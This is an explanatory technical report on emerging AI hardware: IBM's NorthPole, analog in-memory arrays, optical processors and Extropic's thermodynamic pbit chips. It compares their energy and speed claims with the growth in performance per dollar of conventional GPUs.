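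*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3-billion-parameter model spread over 16 NorthPole cards, with one layer on each of 14 cards and the output layer on the other two. The weights and key-value cache stay on the chips, and only a short list of numbers passes from card to card. Serving 28 users, the system produced 28,356 tokens per second, and each user waited just under a millisecond per token. The 16 cards drew 672 watts, not counting the server.

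IBM's headline claim is that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100. That comparison uses the H100 at its fastest setting, with a single user. The same measurements give very different ratios at other settings:

| Hardware | Users | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 72.7× |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 | 4.78 | 8.8× |
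| L4 | 64 | 46.3 | 19.18 | 2.2× |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1.0 | 42.19 | – |

Nvidia's small L4 comes within a factor of about two of NorthPole's energy efficiency, but takes 46 milliseconds per token. None of the GPUs matched NorthPole's speed for each user, even though NorthPole uses 12-nanometre technology, at least a generation older than theirs. NorthPole had the advantage of using 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs had 4-bit weights but did their arithmetic on 16-bit inputs. The researchers also assumed the same GPU power at every setting, which may have made the GPUs look less efficient than they were. They attribute the result mainly to on-chip memory bandwidth and only secondarily to low precision. The best-documented language-model gains from a brain-inspired chip therefore do not require spikes or analog physics.

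IBM's test also raises doubts about some of the Loihi comparisons. Abreu and colleagues reported that Loihi 2 used at least 14 times less energy per token than an H100 running the same model. Their H100 generated 13 tokens per second with that model and at most 23 with a transformer of the same size. IBM's H100 generated 406 per second, even though its model takes up about twice as many bytes. The H100 in the Loihi study was evidently running much slower than it could have. The Jetson ran different software, so the comparison with it may be fairer.

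DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, scaled the design up to a rack of 288 cards. The rack can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each using 84 cards and serving 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token. After retraining for lower precision, the model matched the original's average score on 19 tests. One copy drew 10.0 kilowatts, including servers, which extrapolates to 30 kilowatts for the rack.

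This is about one joule per output token, compared with 0.024 joules in the 2024 test, which counted only the cards. The servers, the fans and the larger model account for part of the increase. Limited on-chip memory probably accounts for some of the rest, since it has room for only 28 users' caches, too few to keep 84 cards busy at once. Doubling the context to 4,096 tokens halves the number of users to 14. All 288 cards together hold about 65 GB, roughly a third of what one B200 holds. A 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 cards in two racks.

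### How a memory array multiplies

NorthPole's memory takes up so much space because it is SRAM, the fast transistor memory in most processors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analog Foundation Models* that SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. They and others at IBM want to store weights in much denser materials, which could eventually be stacked in layers, and to do the multiplication in the memory itself.

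In the common design, a grid of tiny devices stores the weights as conductances, which determine how easily current flows. To multiply a vector by this matrix, the chip goes through four steps:

1. Digital-to-analog converters turn each input number into a voltage and apply it to one row of the grid.
2. In each device, the current equals the voltage times the conductance (Ohm's law), so the device multiplies its input by its weight.
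3. Currents that flow into the same column wire add up (Kirchhoff's law), which gives the sum of the products.
4. Analog-to-digital converters turn each column's total current back into a number.

For column j, the result is

I_j = V_1 × G_1j + V_2 × G_2j + … + V_n × G_nj

where V stands for the voltages and G for the conductances. If two rows carry 0.3 and 0.1 volts and the devices in one column have conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens, the currents are 3 and 2 microamps and the column delivers 5. Every column does this at the same moment, and no weight moves. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight as the difference between two or more devices.

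The converters offset part of the saving. A square grid with n rows does n² multiplications for every 2n conversions, so each conversion supports 32 multiplications in a 64-by-64 grid and 512 in a 1,024-by-1,024 grid. Large grids therefore need fewer conversions per multiplication, but voltage drops along their longer wires, which distorts the result. The power and area of analog circuits also rise exponentially with precision, so Büchel and colleagues assume converters with only 8 bits.

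Most of the noise comes from the memory devices. Even after a chip has written and checked a weight several times, the conductance that stores it is slightly off. That conductance also fluctuates a little at each reading, and in some materials it drifts over days.

### Running language models on noisy arithmetic

Measurements on real analog chips have so far involved small models. In 2023, researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million memory devices spread over five chips. According to *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, these chips lacked the digital cores and working memory that a marketable product would need. A more recent study, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, fits a transformer with 7.1 million distinct weights onto one chip. The model, which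 classifies text but doesn't generate it, averaged 1.8 percent below the digital reference in accuracy across seven tests. Drift lowered accuracy by roughly 5 percent over 30 days, and recalibration reduced that loss to less than 1 percent.

The evidence for larger models comes mostly from simulations. Büchel and colleagues took Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with over 3 billion parameters, and added errors to its weights using a noise model from a real 64-core analog chip. To make the model tolerate noise, they then used the original to generate 20 billion tokens of text and trained a copy to reproduce the original's probabilities, while adding random errors to the copy's weights and clipping the largest ones. Clipping helped more than adding errors, because it lets the remaining weights use more of the available conductance range, which makes the noise smaller in comparison.

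| Version of Phi-3-mini | Average of nine tests (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 70.0 | 79.9 |
| Original, simulated analog noise | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| Retrained, simulated analog noise | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained, rounded to 4 bits for a digital chip | 66.6 | 71.3 |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss and used less than 1 percent as many tokens as the original training. But the retrained model did equally well on a 4-bit digital chip, so the reason to choose analog hardware would have to be energy savings, which the study didn't measure. The simulation also left attention and the key-value cache on digital circuits with 16-bit numbers.

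Noise also affected the model's safety training. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82 percent of harmful requests without noise and 73 percent with it, although the result with noise varied considerably between runs. The retrained version refused 81 percent with noise.

Researchers are now trying larger models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of language models covered 1 to 3 billion parameters, far fewer than mixture-of-experts models usually have, and proposes dividing such models between analog and digital hardware. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) adapted Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters by leaving the original weights fixed in the arrays and training a small set of additional ones. Training these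 is still difficult because a device with a limited number of conductance levels can't register a very small change, so their method accumulates small changes until they are large enough to write.

Diffusion language models may tolerate noise better than most language models. Most models commit to each token as they write it, so an early error affects everything that follows. Diffusion models can leave doubtful tokens to a later round, when more of the context is visible. In *Beyond Autoregression* (November 2026), Feng, Ye and colleagues reported that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary ones, in tests that ran partly on a cluster of 16 analog flash-memory chips. More rounds brought the noisy output closer to the clean output. Extra rounds require more arithmetic, which an analog array could do efficiently.

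### Attention inside memory

Attention is harder to move into analog memory than the weights are. A model's weights stay the same while it runs, but its key-value cache gains an entry with every token. The dense materials that suit weights are a poor fit for these constant updates because they are too slow to write, use too much energy and wear out. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) identifies the cache entries for a text's first and most recent tokens as especially vulnerable to noise, which suggests protecting those entries and tolerating errors elsewhere.

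*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit built from gain cells, which store a value as charge on a capacitor and can take a new one in about 10 nanoseconds. One array of cells compares the current token with the stored tokens, and a second combines the stored information according to the result. Signals travel between the arrays as pulses of varying length, so the circuit avoids most of the energy-intensive analog-to-digital converters. The arrays store values with only 3 bits of precision and keep only the latest 1,024 tokens. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had a perplexity of 1,757 when the team first moved it onto a simulation of this hardware. Rescaling the signals in each layer lowered this to 21, and further training brought the model to about the level of the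 original GPT-2.

In their abstract, they claim up to 100 times lower latency and up to 100,000 times less energy than a GPU. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), a review that Manea co-wrote, puts the energy reduction at up to 10,000 times. Both estimates are for attention alone and come from simulated circuits. For one user of Llama 3 70B with 32,000 tokens of context, the cache takes up 5.3 GB and the weights take up 70 GB, so even if attention required no memory traffic, the total would fall by only about 7 percent. With 50 such users sharing each reading of the weights, it would fall by about 79 percent.

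The charge in a gain cell also leaks. In the silicon version, a stored value decays by 63 percent in 5 milliseconds, enough time for about five tokens at NorthPole's speed. Cells made from other materials can hold their charge for seconds, long enough for the full window of 1,024 tokens at that speed, but they are further from being made in ordinary chip production.

### What cheaper inference would make possible

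The benefits of this hardware would come from doing more of the same computation. None of it would let a model compute something that a digital machine can't. Ulmann and colleagues explain that an analog computer with even slight noise can compute exactly what a digital one can.

Longer reasoning is the most direct benefit. At 2.8 milliseconds per token, a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning in 28 seconds, and at 1 millisecond it takes 10 seconds. So far NorthPole has reached these speeds only with models of 8 and 3 billion parameters. Low-energy inference also lets a model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Büchel and colleagues found that on mathematics problems, more attempts narrowed the gap between the noisy model and the original by 3.6 percentage points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, but by only 0.4 for Phi-3-mini. They cite an estimate that stacked analog memory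 could run mixture-of-experts models with up to 1,000 times less energy than GPUs. If a complete system achieved a tenth of that saving, an operator could make 100 attempts with the energy that one takes now.

Some researchers also hope for much larger models. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building a single trained model permanently into analog hardware, giving up the ability to reprogram it in return for maximum efficiency. It discusses hypothetical models with 10^18 parameters, a million times the 10^12 it gives for a current frontier model.

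Training such a model, with 10^18 parameters, on the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would take 9 × 10^31 FLOPs by the usual formula, about 14 million times as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed. A design that used only some of its parameters for each token would need fewer. Büchel and colleagues consider analog memory "rather unsuitable for training", so other hardware would have to do this computation. Intel hopes that neuromorphic models will one day learn continuously from new data, without periodic retraining. That could reduce the computation needed to keep a model up to date, but the model would still need its initial training.

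## The case for optical and thermodynamic chips

Optical processors multiply with light instead of the electric currents used in analog memory arrays, and their supporters expect this to be faster and waste less energy. Thermodynamic computers differ more from current designs because they use electrical noise to produce samples, so they need generative models built for that purpose.

### Multiplying with light

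The simplest optical multipliers represent numbers as brightness. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes one from Lightelligence. Each input number sets the brightness of a beam. The beams enter a 64-by-64 grid of modulators, each of which lets through a fraction of the light set by its weight, and detectors add up the light at each output. If two beams have brightness 0.8 and 0.5, and their modulators let through 50 and 20 percent, the detector receives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Lightelligence's chip accepts only light or dark inputs, though, and it solves optimisation problems rather than running generative models.

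Other designs use phase, the position of a light wave within its cycle. Waves in step reinforce each other and waves out of step cancel, so phase can represent negative numbers. A mesh of interferometers splits and recombines beams many times, and engineers choose its settings so that it applies the matrix they want. A patterned mask can do something similar in open space. Light from each point on the mask spreads to many points on a sensor behind it, so the mask applies a large matrix to a whole image in one pass.

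Lightmatter, an American company, has built a processor of this general kind. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, it multiplies a vector by a matrix in 200 trillionths of a second. Such processors are also expected to save energy. Electronic chips lose energy charging and discharging their wires to send signals, and Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* that light avoids this loss. Once the weights are in place, the multiplication itself takes very little energy.

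Turning numbers into light and back takes more energy. According to *A large scale photonic matrix processor enabled by charge accumulation*, doing only the matrix products in light makes the circuit much simpler but requires more conversions, because the data keep returning to electronics for the other steps. As with analog memory, larger matrices allow more multiplications per conversion. Patel and Singh cite a modelling study of transformers on optical hardware in which the energy savings appeared mainly with large models and many inputs at once. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) acknowledges that the energy needed for optical arithmetic rises at least exponentially with precision. The company therefore welcomes the trend in AI from 32-bit numbers to as few as 4 bits.

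Optical computing doesn't solve the problem of storing a model's weights. Lightmatter's processor has four 128-by-128 optical cores, which hold 65,536 weights at a time. The processor would have to load new weights more than a million times to produce one token from a model with 70 billion weights. It can reuse each set of weights for many inputs in training, prompt processing and image diffusion, but not when it writes a reply for a single user, so optical arithmetic would do little to speed up the slowest part of a chatbot's work. Lightmatter describes scalable memory as an unresolved challenge.

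### Linking chips with light

Light can also carry data between chips without doing any arithmetic. An optical link turns bits into pulses of light at one end and back into electrical signals at the other. These links are Lightmatter's main business. In its 2025 announcement of the processor, the company wrote that the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips". Its link technology, Passage, carries up to 114 terabits per second. Lightmatter plans successive versions of Passage for 2026, 2027 and 2028, and a full optical computing system for 2030 or later.

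Intel and Nvidia are among the companies pursuing chips that calculate electronically and exchange data optically, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. Much of the investment in photonics for AI therefore supports conventional chips.

### What optical hardware has run

Lightmatter's processor has run the widest range of published tasks, including image recognition with ResNet, text classification with BERT, Atari games, and text generation with NanoGPT, a small language model trained on Shakespeare's writing. The package contains six chips with a million optical components and 50 billion transistors, so a large part of the machine is electronic. It uses a 16-bit format in which blocks of numbers share a scale factor.

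The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. By these figures, it is less efficient than an H100, which draws 700 watts and reaches 1.4 trillion per watt at its 16-bit peak. Lightmatter's website now gives 262 trillion operations per watt, over 300 times what the 2025 figures imply. Since 262 is four times 65.5, this may be the total speed of the four cores, mislabeled as operations per watt.

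Outside assessments of Lightmatter's processor are mixed. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher in Jena who wasn't involved, told heise online that it was ten times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, and comparable to the H100 in performance. He added that Lightmatter had disclosed too little for a conclusive judgement. The company reports accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital systems without retraining. According to heise online, the processor reaches 90 percent of a conventional processor's accuracy when classifying images, but just under 30 percent when answering questions in natural language.

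The German company Q.ANT has run a more demanding type of generative model, a diffusion model that turns one image into another. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* reports that the company demonstrated it in June 2026 on its second-generation processor, along with a model that predicts time series. The processor does the matrix arithmetic with light and works as a co-processor to ordinary electronics. Q.ANT's announcement does not give the diffusion model's size, the numerical precision, the time per image or the energy used. Its figure of 30 times better energy efficiency is a target, and it covers only matrix operations in the optical circuit. In the same announcement, Björn Ommer, who led the research behind Stable Diffusion, was careful to speak conditionally about what it would mean if photonic hardware could run such models efficiently and reliably.

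Lumai, a company in Oxford, is developing optical hardware for language models. It encodes numbers in the brightness of light beams that cross open space, and uses lenses and other passive parts to do the arithmetic. In November 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) agreed to install Lumai's servers in a laboratory that tests new AI hardware under commercial conditions. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* describes a division of labour that suits the technology well, with the optical system processing the prompt and silicon chips doing the memory-limited work of writing the reply.

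Lumai says its system runs production-scale language models, but did not give their size or precision in its announcement. The company expects at least 16 times better energy efficiency than silicon alone and a 90 percent cut in data-centre power. The efficiency figure is possible only if writing the reply takes less than a sixteenth of the original energy. ARIA's tests should show whether either figure is accurate. David Lewis, the agency's chief science and technology officer, called Lumai's technology the most mature optical platform it had evaluated.

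Some academic groups have gone further and let light form the picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optical generative models*, built a system at the University of California, Los Angeles, that works in four steps:

1. A small digital network turns random noise into a pattern of phases.
2. A screen whose pixels delay light by different amounts displays this pattern, and a green laser illuminates it.
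3. The light reaches an array of tiny movable mirrors. Training has fixed their positions, which act as the weights of the decoder.
4. An image sensor records the light that arrives, and that recording is the new image.

Generating the image takes almost no computation apart from the laser and the small digital network. *Optical Generative Models* (2024), the preprint of the same work, reports experiments in which the output followed two different sets of training images. But the mirrors can produce only the type of image they were set for. Another type requires a newly trained decoder, which the same hardware can display.

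*All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University with millions of optical neurons. The chip changes the size of the image's internal representation optically, which avoids slow conversions along the way. Most optical generators use light only to decode seeds that are random or prepared by a computer, according to *Probabilistic image generation conditioned on an optical latent code* (2026). In that paper's system, optics instead compress an input image to a 16-bit code, from which a digital model generates a new image.

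These systems make images. Text would be harder for them because a language model writes one token at a time, whereas a camera can record a whole picture at once. Much of this hardware is also still small. For example, Meyer and colleagues' optical processor, which plugs into the standard AI software PyTorch, has nine inputs and three outputs.

### Sampling from an energy function

A thermodynamic computer represents a probability distribution by an energy function E(x), which assigns a number to every possible state x of its variables. The probability of a state is

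p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Low-energy states are likely and high-energy states are rare. Training lowers the energy of states that resemble the data and raises the energy of others.

Extropic, a start-up founded in 2022, builds such computers from circuits called pbits. A pbit's output flickers at random between two levels, and a control voltage sets how much of the time it spends at each. Suppose that two pbits, s1 and s2, can each be +1 or −1, and that

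E = −0.5 × s1 − s1 × s2

The first term favours s1 = +1, and the second favours equal values. The four states then have these probabilities:

| s1 | s2 | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1.5 | 4.48 | 0.64 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 0.24 |

Here Z has only four terms and comes to 6.96. With 100 pbits it would have about 10^30 terms, far too many to add up. Gibbs sampling, the method Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains, avoids calculating Z by updating one variable at a time:

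1. Start with any values, such as s1 = −1 and s2 = +1.
2. Redraw s1 while s2 stays fixed. With s2 = +1, s1 becomes +1 with probability 4.48 / (4.48 + 0.22) = 0.95. If s2 were −1, the probability would be 0.27.
3. Redraw s2 while s1 stays fixed. If s1 is now +1, s2 becomes +1 with probability 0.88, and if s1 is −1, with probability 0.12.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

In the long run, the pair spends 64 percent of its time in the state where both are +1, 9 percent in the next state in the table, and so on. Each step compares the probabilities of only two states, so Z cancels and never has to be computed.

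In larger networks, each variable becomes +1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2f)), where f is its own bias plus the sum of its neighbours' values, each multiplied by the strength of its coupling. A pbit responds to its control voltage along the same S-shaped curve, so the chip needs to add up the neighbours' contributions as a voltage, and the pbit then generates the random value. If the variables are arranged like the squares of a chessboard, with connections only between black and white, all the black ones can update at once, then all the white ones. The couplings stay in place, and signals travel only along short wires.

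In Extropic's design, the couplings replace the neural network, so the chip shapes the distribution as well as drawing from it. This also answers a general objection to sampling hardware, that language models spend almost none of their computation on the random draw.

### Why one large model gets stuck

Real data come in clusters. A model of clothing pictures would need one low-energy region for shoes and another for trousers, with very few pictures in between. Gibbs sampling changes one variable at a time, so it has to pass through these unlikely states to get from shoes to trousers.

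The two-pbit example shows how slow this can get. With no bias and a coupling of 5 instead of 1, the states with both pbits at +1 and both at −1 are equally likely, but to move between them one pbit must first flip against the other. The chance of that at each update is about 1 in 22,000. With a coupling of 10, it is about 1 in 485 million.

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), most of them at Extropic, describe a mixing–expressivity tradeoff in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. The better a single energy function fits complicated data, the more updates it takes to get a sample independent of the starting point. This also makes training harder, because training relies on samples from the current model, and a sampler stuck in one region produces misleading samples.

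Their remedy, the denoising thermodynamic model, borrows from diffusion. They add noise to the training images in several stages until only random pixels remain, and train a separate energy function to reverse each stage. Each one draws a slightly cleaner image from

p(new image | current image) ∝ exp(−[E_noise(new, current) + E_model(new)])

E_noise ties each pixel of the new image to its value in the current noisy one, and E_model favours realistic images. The ties make crossing easier. Suppose the two pbits with a coupling of 5 have noisy values of +1 and −1. One of these values is probably wrong, and the model should be able to correct either. If each pbit also has a tie of strength 3 to its noisy value, the chance of the unlikely first flip rises from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 56. If the two noisy values agree, the ties make that pair of values overwhelmingly likely, so the sampler rarely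 needs to cross.

The chip holds the output of each stage fixed as the input to the next. With more stages, each one removes less noise and its output is tied more closely to its input, which makes sampling easier. Ordinary diffusion models use many tiny stages, each simple enough for a neural network to describe with a basic distribution. Extropic's chain has only a few stages because each energy function can represent a more complicated distribution.

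### The 10,000-fold estimate

Jelinčič and colleagues trained chains of two to eight steps on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images, with each pixel reduced to black or white. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). They estimate that a chip of their design would use about one ten-thousandth of the energy per image that a GPU running a conventional generator would use for the same quality.

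The estimate for the chip comes from a simple product:

energy = steps × iterations per step × cells × energy per cell update

A 70-by-70 grid has 4,900 cells, each step takes 250 iterations, and each cell update uses an estimated 2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-15 joules). Eight steps therefore use about 2 × 10^-8 joules.

The researchers built only the random-bit circuit. They made it from ordinary transistors and found that its output takes about 100 nanoseconds to become independent of its earlier value. They simulated the rest of the computer on GPUs and used physical models to estimate the energy for the clock, the control voltages and communication between cells. They estimated the energy use of the conventional generators by dividing the number of operations by the GPU maker's stated efficiency, which underestimates their energy use because real programs are less efficient.

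The advantage was much smaller on harder pictures. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a neural network to translate between the photographs and binary codes, and the thermodynamic model generated the codes. This hybrid matched a conventional image generator whose neural network was about ten times larger, which they expect would cut energy use roughly tenfold. The neural network still used most of the energy, so reducing the energy used for sampling any further would hardly have changed the total. They describe the hybrid as a naive first attempt, and training its two parts together might improve it.

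Making the thermodynamic part bigger doesn't always improve performance. Jelinčič and colleagues found that adding hidden variables without adding connections could make it worse. Larger models also needed more iterations, so the energy per image would rise faster than the number of cells.

### Extropic's next chip and other designs

Extropic has shipped dozens of desktop machines built around its first chip, which has only a handful of pbits. In summer 2026 it sent the design of a much larger chip, Z1, to be manufactured. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), Z1 has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours, measures less than 12 millimetres across and should use under 1 watt. The company plans to give customers early access and build a cluster of a billion pbits in 2027.

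*Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one update of every pbit on Z1 will take about 3 × 10^-10 joules. At ten million updates per second, that comes to 3 milliwatts, far below the 1-watt limit. Measurements of the finished chip will show how much power the rest of its circuits add.

Amico and colleagues also address a limitation of energy functions, which have no built-in inputs or outputs. Their compiler takes a program made of random steps and replaces each step with a small energy-based model. The chip holds the input variables fixed, lets the others settle, and reads out some of them as the result. Errors can build up from one step to the next, so a final round of training adjusts the whole sequence. The tests, all run in software, covered problems such as random walks, population changes and daily movements in financial markets.

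Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has proposed a computer that wouldn't need to reach equilibrium. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) describes a network of units whose values vary continuously, like masses joined by springs. Each unit follows Langevin dynamics, so it drifts towards lower energy while thermal noise pushes it about at random. Training adjusts the couplings between units to maximise the probability that the network's natural motion will reverse a noising process. The network would then turn noise into an image in a fixed time, without a neural network directing it. The same training also minimises the heat the network gives off.

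Whitelam showed this in a digital simulation that learned to recover a face from static. A physical version would produce about 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network doing the same task, according to a rough comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*. Whitelam told the magazine that the designs so far are only as capable as small neural networks from around 1990.

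*Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (April 2026) extends this kind of design to networks as large as those in commercial image generators. The paper calculates theoretical savings of about ten million times and proposes a small digital interface of 2,560 parameters to strengthen signals that would otherwise be too weak. The interface reproduced the intended internal signals with a similarity of 0.99 out of 1, but close agreement inside a network doesn't guarantee good pictures after many steps.

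Other researchers keep the neural network on a GPU. In *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026), the GPU calculates the probabilities at each diffusion step, and a computer made of pbits uses them to draw the next image. The pbits sample fast enough to let neighbouring pixels influence one another during the draw, which ordinary diffusion doesn't do because it would take too long on a GPU. This could produce better images or reduce the number of steps. But the GPU still does the energy-intensive part of each step, so any energy saving would have to come from taking fewer steps.

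### The missing route to language models

None of this work has produced a language model. In 2025, Extropic called matching the capabilities of today's language models "the next challenge" and said it would take very large chips and new algorithms. The company's 2026 compiler may make programming easier, but Amico and colleagues didn't apply it to text. David Atienza, a computer engineer at the Swiss university EPFL, says in *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that scaling to large language models without losing performance remains a challenge. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute expects the technology to take decades to reach its full potential.

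Z1's short connections are poorly suited to language. A word can depend on another word thousands of tokens earlier, and attention connects the two in a single step. Each pbit on Z1 connects only to others within about four cells. If the pbits formed one square grid, it would be about 519 cells wide, and an influence would need around 130 updates to cross it. Jelinčič and colleagues concede that there is no particular reason to expect a connection pattern that is easy to wire to suit complicated data. They suggest combining many energy functions in software so that information can travel further.

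Words are also hard to represent. Distinguishing all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary takes 17 pbits, and tokens with similar codes may not have similar meanings. A neural network could translate text into more suitable codes, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but a large one would use up much of the saving.

Extropic's developers reply that language models look the way they do because GPUs were available, and that researchers might have found algorithms suited to another kind of hardware if it had been common. Guillaume Verdon, Extropic's founder, expects the first commercial systems to combine thermodynamic and conventional chips, with the thermodynamic chips doing more of the work later. Jelinčič and colleagues add that slow simulations limited their largest model to about 50,000 pbits, and that early chips should run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

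These are good reasons to expect progress once the chips exist, but developers of current models would have to start again. Normal Computing's *ai inference needs new hardware* objects that pbits require users to train new models, whereas customers want to run the ones they have. Normal has a competing thermodynamic chip, CN101, which uses digital circuits to generate images and simulate molecules. ARIA (2026), which supports Normal's work, says that CN101 works in silicon but that it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

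Extropic's planned cluster would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train thermodynamic models of increasing size on text and measure whether their predictions keep improving, as happened with conventional language models. They would also need to count the energy used by any neural network that translates the text.

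## The case that conventional chips will supply most of the gains

Conventional chips already run the largest generative models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Supporters of conventional hardware argue that a new kind of computer has to beat these trends, not just the chips on sale today.

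### How much performance a dollar buys

To calculate the 49 percent, Epoch AI gives each chip a score, which is its peak number of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 1.6 × 10^16. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Dividing by its 2025 price of $26,000 gives about 6.1 × 10^11 per dollar. For each quarter, the calculation is

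performance per dollar = total score of all chips sold ÷ total amount buyers paid for them

so the chips that attract the most spending count the most. The result rose from 5.6 × 10^11 in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, after adjustment for inflation. A trend line through the twelve quarters gives 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Three years of data with one large jump are a weak basis for a forecast. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* covers a longer period and finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32 percent growth a year.

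The prices are not directly comparable either. Nvidia's include its profit margin, while Google's and Amazon's are roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, but part of that gap is Nvidia's profit.

Peak specifications are also a poor guide to how much text a chip will produce. Sevilla fitted a model of text generation to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia GPUs and found that the GPUs reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. Output also depends on how the chips are arranged. As *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* explains, Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform runs the compute-intensive and memory-intensive phases of inference on different GPUs, which raises output without changing any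 GPU's peak specifications.

Peak figures can also understate progress. Li estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold.

### What a hundredfold gain would be worth

If training computation grows by a factor of 5 each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4, to pay for more chips and longer runs. That is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year, although the two trends start in different years. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in computation.

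Using more chips has probably contributed most to the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Longer training runs have helped too, but they can't keep getting longer, because newer chips and methods would overtake a run before it finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power behind leading runs grows about 2.4 times a year. Growth in training computation would slow to roughly that rate if runs stopped getting longer.

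Suppose a new device suddenly made complete training runs 100 times more efficient. The number of years of ordinary progress this would equal is log 100 / log g, where g is the yearly growth factor:

| Trend | Growth per year | Years of growth equal to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in leading training runs | 5× | 2.9 |
| Computing power behind those runs | 2.4× | 5.3 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 11.5 |

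The top row makes the strongest case for conventional chips, because it implies that developers would have reached the same scale within three years anyway, though by spending 3.4 times as much each year. The bottom row is the fairer comparison for a buyer with a fixed budget, and 11.5 years is a long lead. Under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, 100 times the computation would lower a language model's loss by about 21 percent.

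The device's lead would also shrink before it reached the market. If it were 100 times better than today's chips but took five years to arrive, conventional chips improving at 49 percent a year would by then be 7.3 times better, leaving the device with about a 14-fold advantage. Over Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66 percent, the remaining advantage would be between 8-fold and 21-fold, which is still large if it applies to the whole computation. A device that started out only ten times better would end up about 1.4 times better at the 49 percent rate.

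### Where the recent gains came from

Some of the speed came from shorter numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number has only 16 codes. In the widely used MXFP4 format, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and the corresponding negative values, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor. If the scale factor is 1/64, a weight of 0.05 becomes 3.2, which the chip rounds to 3. That represents 0.047, an error of about 6 percent, but errors in different weights partly cancel when the chip adds up thousands of products.

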